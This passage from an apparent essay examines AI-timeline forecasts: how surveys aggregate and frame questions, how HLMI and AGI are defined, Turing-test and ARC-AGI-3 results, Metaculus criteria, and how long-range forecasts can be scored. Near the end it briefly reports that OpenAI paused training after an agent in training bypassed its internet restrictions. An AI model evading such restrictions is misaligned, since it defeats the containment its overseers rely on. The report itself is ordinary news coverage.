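For the five invented respondents from earlier, Ana, Ben, Chloe, David and Emma, the median 90% year is 2075. Their chances for 2075 were 97%, 94%, 90%, 70% and 40%, which average only 78%. By 2120 the first three are practically certain, David is at 90% and Emma is perhaps at 60%, so the average reaches 90%. The same five opinions therefore give a 90% year of 2075 by the median and about 2120 by the average.

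In the averaged curve, Emma alone can keep the group below 90% for decades. If more than a tenth of a group were certain that the event would never happen, the true average would never reach 90%. The fitted curves hide this because a gamma curve always rises towards 100%, so it passes 90% in some year. (For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years.) A date like 2288 therefore depends heavily on a minority of sceptics and on the shape of a curve centuries beyond the years most respondents were thinking about.

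In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues used a third method. They also fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, but then took the median of the curves' shape parameters and the median of their scale parameters. This gives something like the curve of a typical respondent. It is less sensitive to extreme answers and gives an earlier 90% year.

They also applied the new method to the 2016 answers, which allows a rough estimate of how much the method matters. The 50% year barely changed, from 2061 with averaged curves to 2058 with the new method. The new method put the 90% year at 2106. The table gives no averaged 90% year for 2016, but the averaged 10% and 50% years were almost the same in 2016 (2025 and 2061) as in 2022 (2029 and 2060). The averaged 90% year for 2016 was therefore probably in the 2200s as well. If so, the choice of method accounts for more than a century of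 the gap between 2107 and 2288.

The choice of average doesn't explain the gap between 2075 and 2107, since both dates come from medians of a sort. The gap probably comes from leaving out the "never" answers, since restoring them brings the 2012–13 survey close to the 2109 given by Walsh's AI experts. Compared on roughly equal terms, the surveys from 2012 to 2019 mostly put the 90% year shortly after 2100. I wouldn't give this agreement much weight, because the later surveys asked about a harder event, which should have produced later dates.

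AI Impacts lists different figures for the 2019 survey: 2039, 2059 and 2119. These are exactly 20, 40 and 100 years after the survey, which suggests that someone took the median of people's raw answers. The figures match the answers of 27 people from the 2016 survey whom Zhang and colleagues had recontacted, and may well come from that group instead of the main sample.

### Every task and every job

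The forecast dates depend more on the wording of the question than on the arithmetic. The 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked most respondents when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked the others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The first group gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years, and the second group gave a 50% chance within 122 years.

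This is very strange. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, planning operations, cutting and stitching. If machines could do every task better, including the task of fitting the others together, it's hard to see what would be left of the job for a human to do better. The second event should come no later than the first, yet researchers in every round of the survey have put it more than half a century later:

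| Survey | 50% year, every task | 50% year, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". They may also have pictured firms actually replacing their staff, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

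The order of the questions could also affect the answers. Before giving a date for the automation of all occupations, respondents had to give dates for four particular jobs and then name one that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the job that is hardest to automate will probably give a later date. In 2023, the most popular category for that last job was computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field.

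In the 2016 survey, respondents who had studied in Asia predicted that machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task in 30 years, but that the AI researcher's job would not be automated for 109 years. These forecasts are inconsistent, because AI research is one of those tasks. Different random subsets of respondents answered the two questions, so no individual need have contradicted themselves, but random subsets of the same population shouldn't differ by almost eighty years.

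### Naming a year and naming a probability

Survey researchers can fix a probability and ask for the year, as Müller and Bostrom did ("By what year is there a 50% chance?"), or fix a year and ask for the probability ("How likely is it within 40 years?"). Both questions are about the same probability curve, so someone who gives a date 20 years away for a 50% chance should answer "50%" when asked how likely it is within 20 years.

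Researchers' forecasts depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half of their respondents to name the years by which machines would reach given probabilities of doing every task, and the other half to name the probabilities for given years. The first group gave machines a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group within 34 years. The headline figure of 2047 comes from giving the two halves equal weight.

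Answers differed even more among the people Zhang and colleagues recontacted in 2019. The 27 who were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance gave a median of 40 years. The 22 who were asked for the probability within 40 years gave a median of 10%. The groups were small, so chance could explain some of the difference, but all of the surveys that tried both forms of the question found a difference in the same direction.

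People asked for the year that matches a 90% chance may feel obliged to give a sensible-looking one, while people asked for the probability of a strange event may start from a low number. Nobody knows which form of question gives more accurate forecasts. But Müller and Bostrom used only the form that gives earlier dates, so asking for probabilities instead would probably have produced a date later than 2075.

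### Where the respondents studied

The 2016 survey also found a large regional difference. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. For China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, the medians were 28 and 76 years.

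These researchers publish at the same conferences and read the same papers, and many of those who studied in Asia now work elsewhere, so it's unlikely that one group knew more about the technology than the other. The two groups' forecasts for when machines could drive lorries were within half a year of each other.

Later surveys found a smaller gap in the same direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that respondents from Asian universities expected human-level machine intelligence 49% sooner than those from North American ones. That figure seems to be the raw coefficient from a regression on logarithms, which converts to about 38%. Zhang and colleagues ask anyone citing this result to mention that it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. In 2023 the difference between Asia and all other regions combined was 11 years.

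The date therefore depends on who publishes at the conferences. If more authors from Chinese universities get papers accepted next year, the 50% year could move earlier without anyone changing their mind. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference in the 2016 survey. This makes the low response rates less worrying, because the researchers who didn't answer that survey had longer careers and more citations than those who did.

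### From 2061 to 2042

The question about every task has stayed the same since 2016, so it best shows how opinion has changed. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the 2016 survey with almost identical questions, and the 50% year moved only from 2061 to 2060. It then fell to 2047 in the October 2023 survey and to 2042 in the December 2024 survey.

The 50% year could stay the same for six years only if forecasters saw some evidence of faster progress than they had expected. Otherwise, a forecaster has to rule out the years that pass without the event, which moves her 50% year later. Suppose she gave the event a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2025, and it didn't happen. Her new 50% year is the one by which she had originally put the chance at 55%, because half of the remaining 90% lies before it.

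The forecast date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers seem to have revised their dates because they saw systems do things they hadn't expected so soon. The 2023 survey also sampled six publication venues instead of two, but that didn't cause the shift, since respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest.

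The change may have been less orderly than that. Grace and colleagues also asked in both years about 32 narrower abilities, such as folding laundry and writing a bestseller. On average, the dates for these moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. A date ten years away has less room to move than one 38 years away, which explains part of the difference. But the nearer dates also moved much less in proportion, while the time to the distant date fell by about a third. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between a person's dates for the narrower abilities and their date for human-level machine intelligence. There should be a correlation if researchers work out the date for human-level machine intelligence from the dates for narrower abilities. It seems more likely that many of them rely on a general impression of how fast the field is moving, and in 2023 that impression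 had just changed.

The date also moved earlier both times, which could mean that researchers react too slowly. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next year should move it now. Two changes are too few to show that researchers are slow to react, but a reader who guessed in 2023 that the next survey would give an earlier date was right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 in 2026, later than the survey's 2042, but the questions are so different that this probably doesn't mean expectations have moved later. The institute's threshold is stricter than the survey's because it requires a product on sale that beats strong professionals, but more lenient because it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. The 2050 figure also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that condition, the institute's 50% year could be as late as 2065, which would put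 the two forecasts more than twenty years apart. Nobody can tell from these numbers how much of the gap is disagreement about AI.

### Does building AI make someone good at forecasting it?

AI researchers are worth asking because they know what current systems can't do and have seen which earlier obstacles were overcome and which remain. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* points out that progress in computer hardware, solar energy and some other technologies has been surprisingly regular over long periods. People who work in a field may be able to detect such regularity. The average of many guesses also tends to be more accurate than a single guess.

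Experts' knowledge seems to affect their answers. Walsh put his question to 200 AI experts and to 548 people who had read an online article about a poker-playing AI. The experts' 50% year was 2061, and the readers' was 2039. The experts evidently weren't repeating what the public thought, though they may have been too cautious.

The case against relying on AI researchers' forecasts is that knowing how to build something and predicting when others will finish it are different skills. Grace and colleagues say this about their own respondents, who, as far as anyone knows, have no special training in forecasting. The date also depends on investment, chip supply and regulation, and an expert in training neural networks may know little about these. Weather forecasters can learn from seeing the next day whether they were right, but nobody has ever had that kind of feedback on a forecast of human-level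 AI. Philip Tetlock's long-running study of political forecasts found that experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation.

Walsh worried about enthusiasts, and AI Impacts also points out that people are usually too optimistic about their own projects. The economist Robin Hanson tried to get around this by asking roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfield had come towards human ability in the past twenty years. Most said 10% or less. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take about 200 years. The method has the advantage of asking experts about something they have seen, but it assumes a steady pace, and similar questions in the 2016 survey don't seem to have produced such long times.

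I find the case against stronger for distant dates, mainly because of the framing effects. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, such as one researcher being too hopeful and another too gloomy, but it can't remove an error that everyone shares. In 2023 the two halves of the sample gave 17 and 34 years for the same event, so at least one half must be wrong by more than eight years. If "every task" and "every occupation" are the same event, at least one of the 2023 dates, 2047 and 2116, is wrong by more than thirty years.

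## How would anyone know that human-level AI had arrived?

Survey respondents only had to imagine human-level AI, but deciding whether it has arrived requires comparing an actual machine with a definition. The definitions in these forecasts are too loose for that. In 2075, two fair-minded people could examine the same machine and disagree about whether it qualified as the survey's "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI).

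### Two judges and one definition

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...", but they regretted not specifying "most", which can be read in more than one way. Suppose a small country has ten professions. Seven are desk jobs with 300 workers between them, and the other three are driving, nursing and building, with 700. If a machine masters only the desk jobs, a judge who counts professions will conclude that HLMI has arrived, because the machine can do seven out of ten, while a judge who counts workers will conclude that it hasn't, because those seven employ only 30% of workers.

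*2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts with verdicts, includes one that uses a different measure. Andrew Critch defines AGI as AI that can cheaply replace people in the "power-weighted majority of human jobs". By this definition, a machine that could replace ministers and chief executives might count for more than one that could replace every waiter.

The "typical human" is presumably the typical worker in each profession, but the phrase could also mean the typical member of the public, who can't remove an appendix. On that reading, a machine could exceed the standard for surgery without operating at all, because an untrained person's attempt would do more harm than no surgery.

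"Carry out" is even less precise. A radiologist reads scans, but she also talks to frightened patients, trains junior doctors and answers for her mistakes. One person might be satisfied once a machine reads scans as well as she does, while another might want it to do her whole job unsupervised for a year. Law raises a different problem, because a machine could draft and argue better than most lawyers and still not be allowed to practise without a licence.

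Müller and Bostrom saw it as a merit of their definition that a machine meeting it could very likely pass a classic Turing test. Passing the test, however, would not show that a machine met the definition.

### Four criteria and the systems of late 2026

The Turing test is the oldest criterion, and language models now pass the usual versions of it. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known recent study. Their judges questioned a person and a model on a split screen for five minutes, or for fifteen in a replication, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. When instructed to play a particular character, GPT-4.5 was taken for the human in 73% of games. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the instructions matter a great deal, and with the best ones Jones and Bergen found for the older GPT-4, it was taken for human in only 49.7% of games.

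A score of 73% is odd because judges would pick even a perfect imitation as the human only half the time. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) therefore treats any score above 50% as a sign that the experiment went wrong. A more charitable explanation is that the judges had a mistaken idea of how people write, and a test in Finland gives this some support.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. They expected it to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, but it passed. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human, and 3 were undecided. The judges did worst when they relied on language, mostly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer.

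The pass mark was low, however. The model passed unless the judges did significantly better than chance, which takes about 24 correct answers in a group of 36, so it would still have passed if 23 judges had correctly identified it.

Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got the opposite result with GPT-4. He set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. Since his participants needed more than five minutes, he suspects that short time limits explain the earlier passes. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, so time alone can't explain the different results. But the Finnish judges asked only about five questions each, and ChatGPT 5.2 is a much newer model than GPT-4.

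The second criterion is benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with a score. The benchmark that caused the most argument in 2026 was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's strongest model.

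The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by OpenAI that also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long sessions. These features matter more than how much the model reasons. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

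OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, reports the 99.9% score and claims that the model has reached the top of the benchmark. News sites then compared that score with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, which had used the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had made the same comparison itself.

It isn't obvious which score is fairer. A person playing the game remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, so the adapter is arguably closer to human conditions. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it, which Astra can't yet do. ARC Prize also says that even the higher score doesn't amount to AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike the real world.

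The third criterion, most professions, is much harder to check. The closest test in OpenAI's results is OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. The test covers a good deal of office work, but not jobs such as nursing or lorry driving. It also doesn't measure whether Astra could keep a job, which mostly requires doing many such tasks in a row and noticing when one has gone wrong.

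The last criterion is Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI, which requires machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task. A single exception is enough to fail it, and ARC-AGI-3 may be one. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, which comes to less than $18 a game. Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay for more than a thousand human attempts. Astra is better than the typical tester at these games, at least in the adapter, but people are probably still cheaper.

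| Criterion | Verdict for late 2026 | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Passed in ordinary versions | Expert judges and long questioning |
| Benchmark (ARC-AGI-3) | 62.7% or 99.9% | The choice of harness |
| Most professions | Not shown | How one counts professions, and whether a robot is needed |
| Better and cheaper at every task | Not met | Nothing short of a very different machine |

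Many disputes about whether AGI has arrived are about which row to read. Two people can agree on everything Astra can do, yet one can say AGI came in 2025 because they go by the Turing test, while the other can say it is decades away because they go by every task. The definitions in *2025 in AI predictions* are even further apart. The programmer Victor Taelin counted any algorithm as AGI if it proves theorems as well as he does in a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs). David Patterson wanted AI that can do all jobs. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested a system that could come up with relativity from what Einstein knew at the time.

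### Moving goalposts

People who are impressed by AI often complain that the definition of intelligence changes each time a machine meets it, so no machine can ever qualify. Chess was supposed to require intelligence, but it stopped counting after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity of the term AGI to researchers who were frustrated with single-task projects like Deep Blue.

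The usual reply is that when a machine passes a test, this can show that the test was a poor measure. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* contrasts the 73% result with mistakes few people would make, such as miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". It likens language models more to wheels than to legs, since wheels are faster on a road but useless on a staircase.

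Tests designed for people can mislead when a machine takes them. A medical student who passes her exams can usually also take a patient's history and notice that he looks ill, because people tend to pick up these skills together. Examiners therefore don't have to test everything. A machine may have some of these skills without the others, so its pass is weaker evidence of the skills the exam didn't test.

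The reply can also become an excuse. One way to tell is whether the critic named the test's limits before a machine passed it. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score would not be proof of AGI. But it had also expected machines to keep needing more moves than people to solve a game, and Astra needed fewer than the median tester on 96% of levels. Someone who had defined intelligence by that gap would now have to accept that Astra had closed it, or explain why the gap should not have mattered.

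Segersven and Henttonen think critics underrate the Turing test. In their view, it measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, which takes real competence. They cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

### Far above in some things, below in others

Like the model in the climbing test, AI systems are uneven, and this is a problem for any single threshold. Suppose a typical worker scores 100 at each of five tasks, and a machine scores as follows:

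| Programming | Bookkeeping | Translation | Comforting a patient | Plumbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 300 | 60 | 0 |

The machine's average score of 252 is far above the human level. It also beats people at three of the five tasks, so it meets the standard of "most" tasks. It fails the standard of every task, and would still fail if its programming score rose to 5,000.

By the time the machine's plumbing score reached 100, its other scores would probably have risen too. The first machine to match people at everything would then be far better than people at most things, and might look more like a superintelligence than a human equal. So AI may never be at the human level, because it could go from being worse than people in some important way to being much better overall.

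This has already made forecasts harder to check. In 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. *2025 in AI predictions* rated the prediction "mostly false" but noted that "jagged capabilities make evaluation difficult".

### Metaculus's written criteria

The obvious remedy is to write down in advance exactly what will count. The forecasting site Metaculus does this in two questions with well over a thousand forecasters each. A user called Anthony opened the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. It requires a single system that can do four things:

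1. Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a prize for a text-only test.
2. Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous "it", like the one about the suitcase and the boot.
3. Do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, from images of the pages.
4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play.

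The question has also changed over time. An early version on Metaculus was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* and required the system's training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Later copies omit this limit, which outsiders could hardly have checked.

By February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick had counted three of the four as done, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But the question requires a single system, and those are three different models. The Turing test claim is also doubtful, because Metaculus's administrators have read that item as requiring fairly well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) picked it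 as the hardest of the four for that reason.

The second question is about the "first general AI system", and the wording appears in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a site where people bet play money. It has four harder requirements:

1. Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine.
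2. Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions, when given a suitable robot body.
3. Answer exam questions in a wide range of subjects, with at least 75% right in every subject and 90% on average.
4. Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The system also has to be "unified", so a developer can't meet the requirement by combining four specialised programs. It should, for example, be able to describe what it is doing while it builds the car.

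If the wheels of the Ferrari fall off, anyone can see that the machine has failed without a theory of intelligence. The requirements are also public, so forecasters at least have the same event in mind.

These criteria still require a lot of judgement, because somebody has to decide whether the car is "satisfactorily" assembled and whether a test was well designed. The question can resolve through a demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts he picks. The second option lets the company with the most to gain announce the result, provided that people find the statement credible.

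The larger omission is work, since a system could meet all eight requirements without being able to look after a patient. The requirements also hardly test reliability, because one successful demonstration is enough for the model car. People disagree about whether even the harder question is too easy. A tiny market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance that it is at 76%. Matuschak's notes, in a comment that seems to be about the same criteria, describe them as closer to "a weak ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Both views make some sense, because almost anyone can build a model car but few people could score 75% in every subject.

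### How the medians moved

The median dates moved in both directions. The figures for October 2025 come from Anthony's question page, the one for March 2026 from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and the later ones from lists of questions on Metaculus:

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | October 2027 | — | June 2028 | September 2027 |
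| First general AI system | June 2033 | September 2032 | February 2033 | November 2030 |

Between October 2025 and June 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved eight months later, so it stayed two years away. Both dates then jumped earlier, the second by more than two years, possibly because Astra came out in September. The Decoder reported an even earlier median for weakly general AI, January 2026, but that month passed with the question still open.

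The October list on Metaculus shows the range that contains the middle half of the probability. For weakly general AI, that range began on 23 September 2026, about a month before the date of the copy. The nearly two thousand forecasters therefore gave about a 25% chance that the event had already happened, even though the question has four written requirements. Some may not have updated old forecasts. But the belief can also be sensible, because the question resolves to the day when the developers first described the system in public, even if the judges accept it much later.

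The same list gives a median of 28 months from weakly general AI to superintelligence. Counting from September 2027, a machine far beyond human ability would arrive in January 2030. Taken at face value, that is ten months before the "first general AI system", which can build a model Ferrari. The comparison is rough, because medians of lopsided forecasts can't simply be added and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence.

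### A bet with a named judge

Two people who disagree can avoid much of this by agreeing on a referee. *2025 in AI predictions* gives the terms of such a bet, made in 2025 between Michael Druggan and a user called ludwigABAP. On 31 December 2030, a mathematician who posts as @littmath is to judge whether AI has generated any interesting mathematical research. Druggan receives $1,000 if the answer is yes and pays $1,000 if it is no.

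The bet has a clear date, stakes and judge. It doesn't define "interesting", but the bettors don't need a definition because they are betting on what the judge will say. OpenAI already claims that Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, but it is unclear whether that will impress the judge in 2030.

Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, made a bet with @littmath that has more detailed terms. Within five years, AI has to be able to produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal, for at most $100,000 each. The price limit prevents a win through massive spending, and the journal gives outsiders some idea of the standard.

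Both bets are about mathematics, which makes them easier to settle than a bet on human-level AI. A mathematician can read a paper and assess it, but no single referee could assess a machine's work across most human professions. Two people betting on human-level AI would also first have to agree on what "most" means.

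## Can a forecast of 90% by 2075 be shown to be wrong?

Suppose everyone accepts the definition and the judges, and agrees on 31 December 2075 whether high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists. Chloe, one of the five invented respondents from earlier, gave it a 90% chance by then. Its absence wouldn't prove her forecast wrong, because she allowed a one in ten chance of that. Nor would its existence prove her right, since someone who said 60% expected it too. A single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, but it can still be evidence for or against hers, and there are standard ways to work out how strong that evidence is.

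### Scoring one event

A scoring rule grades a forecast by comparing its stated probability with the outcome. The Brier score for one event is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecast of 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and lower is again better.

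Here is how Chloe compares with Karl, a sceptic who gives HLMI a 20% chance by 2075:

| | Brier, HLMI by 2075 | Brier, no HLMI | Log, HLMI by 2075 | Log, no HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe (90%) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Karl (20%) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |

Both rules give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Suppose Chloe believes 70% but is tempted to say 90% to sound more decisive. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she says 70%, and 0.25 if she says 90%. A cruder rule, such as the plain distance between p and o, would give her the best expected score for saying 100%.

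A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets the worst possible Brier score of 1, but an infinitely bad log score. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) call this infinite penalty "a loss of all credibility for eternity" in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. They prefer the Brier score for routine events and the log score when it is important not to dismiss a possible catastrophe.

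A score doesn't directly tell a reader whom to believe. For that she needs Bayes' rule, which says to multiply her odds between two views by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. If HLMI arrives, Chloe gave that 90% and Karl gave it 20%, so the odds move towards Chloe by 4.5 to 1. If it doesn't, Karl gave that 80% and Chloe 10%, so they move towards Karl by 8 to 1. (The log scores contain the same information. Chloe's lead of 1.50 if HLMI arrives is the natural logarithm of 4.5, and Karl's lead of 2.08 if it doesn't is the logarithm of 8.)

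These numbers are modest for a wait of half a century. If machines surpassed human intelligence by 2075, a reader who had trusted Chloe and Karl equally would end up 82% confident in Chloe's view. A reader who had thought Karl ten times as likely to be right would still favour him by about two to one. Karl's forecast is also far from Chloe's, which makes the two easier to tell apart. An arrival would favour Chloe by only 1.2 to 1 over someone who said 75%.

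### Seventy events

Calibration is a stricter test. If Chloe is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the events she gives a 90% chance will happen. If a reader suspects that only 75% of them happen, how many of her forecasts must the reader check to find out?

Twenty forecasts are too few to reliably distinguish a forecaster who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 75% of the time. The first would miss two on average and the second five. If the reader accepts Chloe as well calibrated when she misses at most three, a forecaster who is right 90% of the time would fail the same test 13% of the time, and one who is right 75% of the time would pass it 23% of the time. With seventy forecasts and a limit of eleven misses, both error rates fall to just over 4%.

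The seventy events have to be independent, but forecasts of HLMI all depend on the same event. If all 170 people in the 2012–13 survey had said 90% by 2075, they would all have been right or wrong together, and we would have learned no more from the result than if one person had made the forecast. Asking more people gives a better idea of what researchers believe, but doesn't test whether they are right. Chloe's figures for 2040, 2060 and 2075 don't help much either, because if HLMI arrived in 2035, all three would come true at once. Someone could collect seventy different technologies with a 90% forecast for 2075, but one long war might delay most of them past that date.

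A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing anything. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives the example of someone who predicts a 50% chance of heads on a fair coin. Tetlock and colleagues therefore split the Brier score into calibration and refinement, which is the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't. When they graded old forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons, specialists scored better than other educated people, but nearly all of their lead came from refinement, and the two groups were almost equally well calibrated.

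They also regret that forecasters get feedback from only one run of history. They write that nobody can know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of no nuclear war in those 25 years would be 28%, so that outcome is less than four times as likely under the tiny risk as under the large one.

### Decades of silence

A bad forecast may not start to look bad until many years have passed. Suppose Chloe's 10%, 50% and 90% years are the survey medians, 2022, 2040 and 2075, with straight lines between them. (This is a simplification, because the medians come from a group, not one person.) Her curve then gives HLMI a 19% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and so an 81% chance of not arriving by then.

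If it hasn't arrived by the end of year t, she has to remove the probability she gave to the years that have passed and rescale the rest:

P(by 2075, given none by t) = (F(2075) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

Suppose a forecaster gave HLMI a 19% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 90% chance by 2075. If it has not arrived by 2026, her 2075 figure becomes (0.90 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19), or about 88%, so fourteen years without HLMI lower her forecast by two points.

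The same formula gives the later rows below. The last column compares her with Karl, assuming he spreads his 20% evenly from 2013 to 2075.

| No HLMI by the end of | Chloe's chance for 2075 | Odds moved towards Karl |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 88% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 2040 | 80% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 2060 | 63% | 3.1 to 1 |
| 2070 | 36% | 5.2 to 1 |
| 2075 | 0% | 8 to 1 |

If machines have not surpassed human intelligence by 2060, a forecaster who gave 90% by 2075 could still call the event likely, and her critics would have only a weak case against her. Her 50% year changes sooner. It moves from 2040 to 2048 if the event has not happened by the end of 2026, which is a good reason for a forecaster to publish more than her 90% year.

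The calculation considers only the fact that HLMI hasn't arrived. In real life Chloe would also see what new things machines could do, and a few years of rapid progress could easily raise her figure for 2075 even without HLMI.

### If people slow AI down

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume there would be no "major negative disruption", but didn't list what would count as one. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015) lists possible disruptions, including the collapse of society, the end of steady improvement in computer chips, a shortage of easy discoveries, and "disinclination to proceed" because of safety worries.

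Nobody would hold Chloe to her date if society collapsed. A shortage of easy discoveries would not excuse a miss, because she was forecasting how difficult the research would be. A deliberate slowdown is harder to classify, and there were real examples in 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The same month, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to coordinate on the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate.

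A two-week pause in AI development would hardly affect a date 49 years away, but an international agreement that held for thirty years could delay it a great deal. If the date was then missed, Chloe would be wrong unless she had attached conditions to her forecast, because how people react to AI is part of the future she claimed to describe. The AI Futures Project's forecasters did attach a condition to their date of 2027. They assumed that nobody deliberately slows progress, so a slowdown would void their forecast and it would not be scored. It is unclear whether a slowdown would also void the forecasts in the 2012–13 survey, which assumed that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. People who want a slowdown would hardly call it negative, and most scientific activity would continue.

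An exception like that lets the forecaster excuse a miss, because some slowdown can always be found afterwards. The forecaster can prevent this by forecasting the condition as well. Chloe could put the chance of a lasting slowdown at 20%, and the chance of HLMI by 2075 at 95% without one and 70% with one. Her overall forecast would then be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 90%. Whatever happens, judges can score the overall 90%, the 20% for a slowdown, and whichever conditional figure applies.

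Splitting a forecast this way can show who was right about what. Tetlock and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 1997 who thought the North Korean state had a 20% chance of surviving ten years, and a 90% chance of becoming a nuclear power if it did. A second forecaster put the chance of survival at 90% and the chance of nuclear weapons, if the state survived, at 20%. Both therefore gave an 18% chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea by 2007. The state survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so both would have got a poor Brier score of 0.67. That score would not have shown that the first forecaster understood the weapons programme and the second understood the regime.

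### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect the event it describes. Investors who believe that human-level AI is ten years away may fund research that makes the forecast come true. Governments that believe it may restrict that research, which they would have little reason to do today if they expected powerful AI in 2300.

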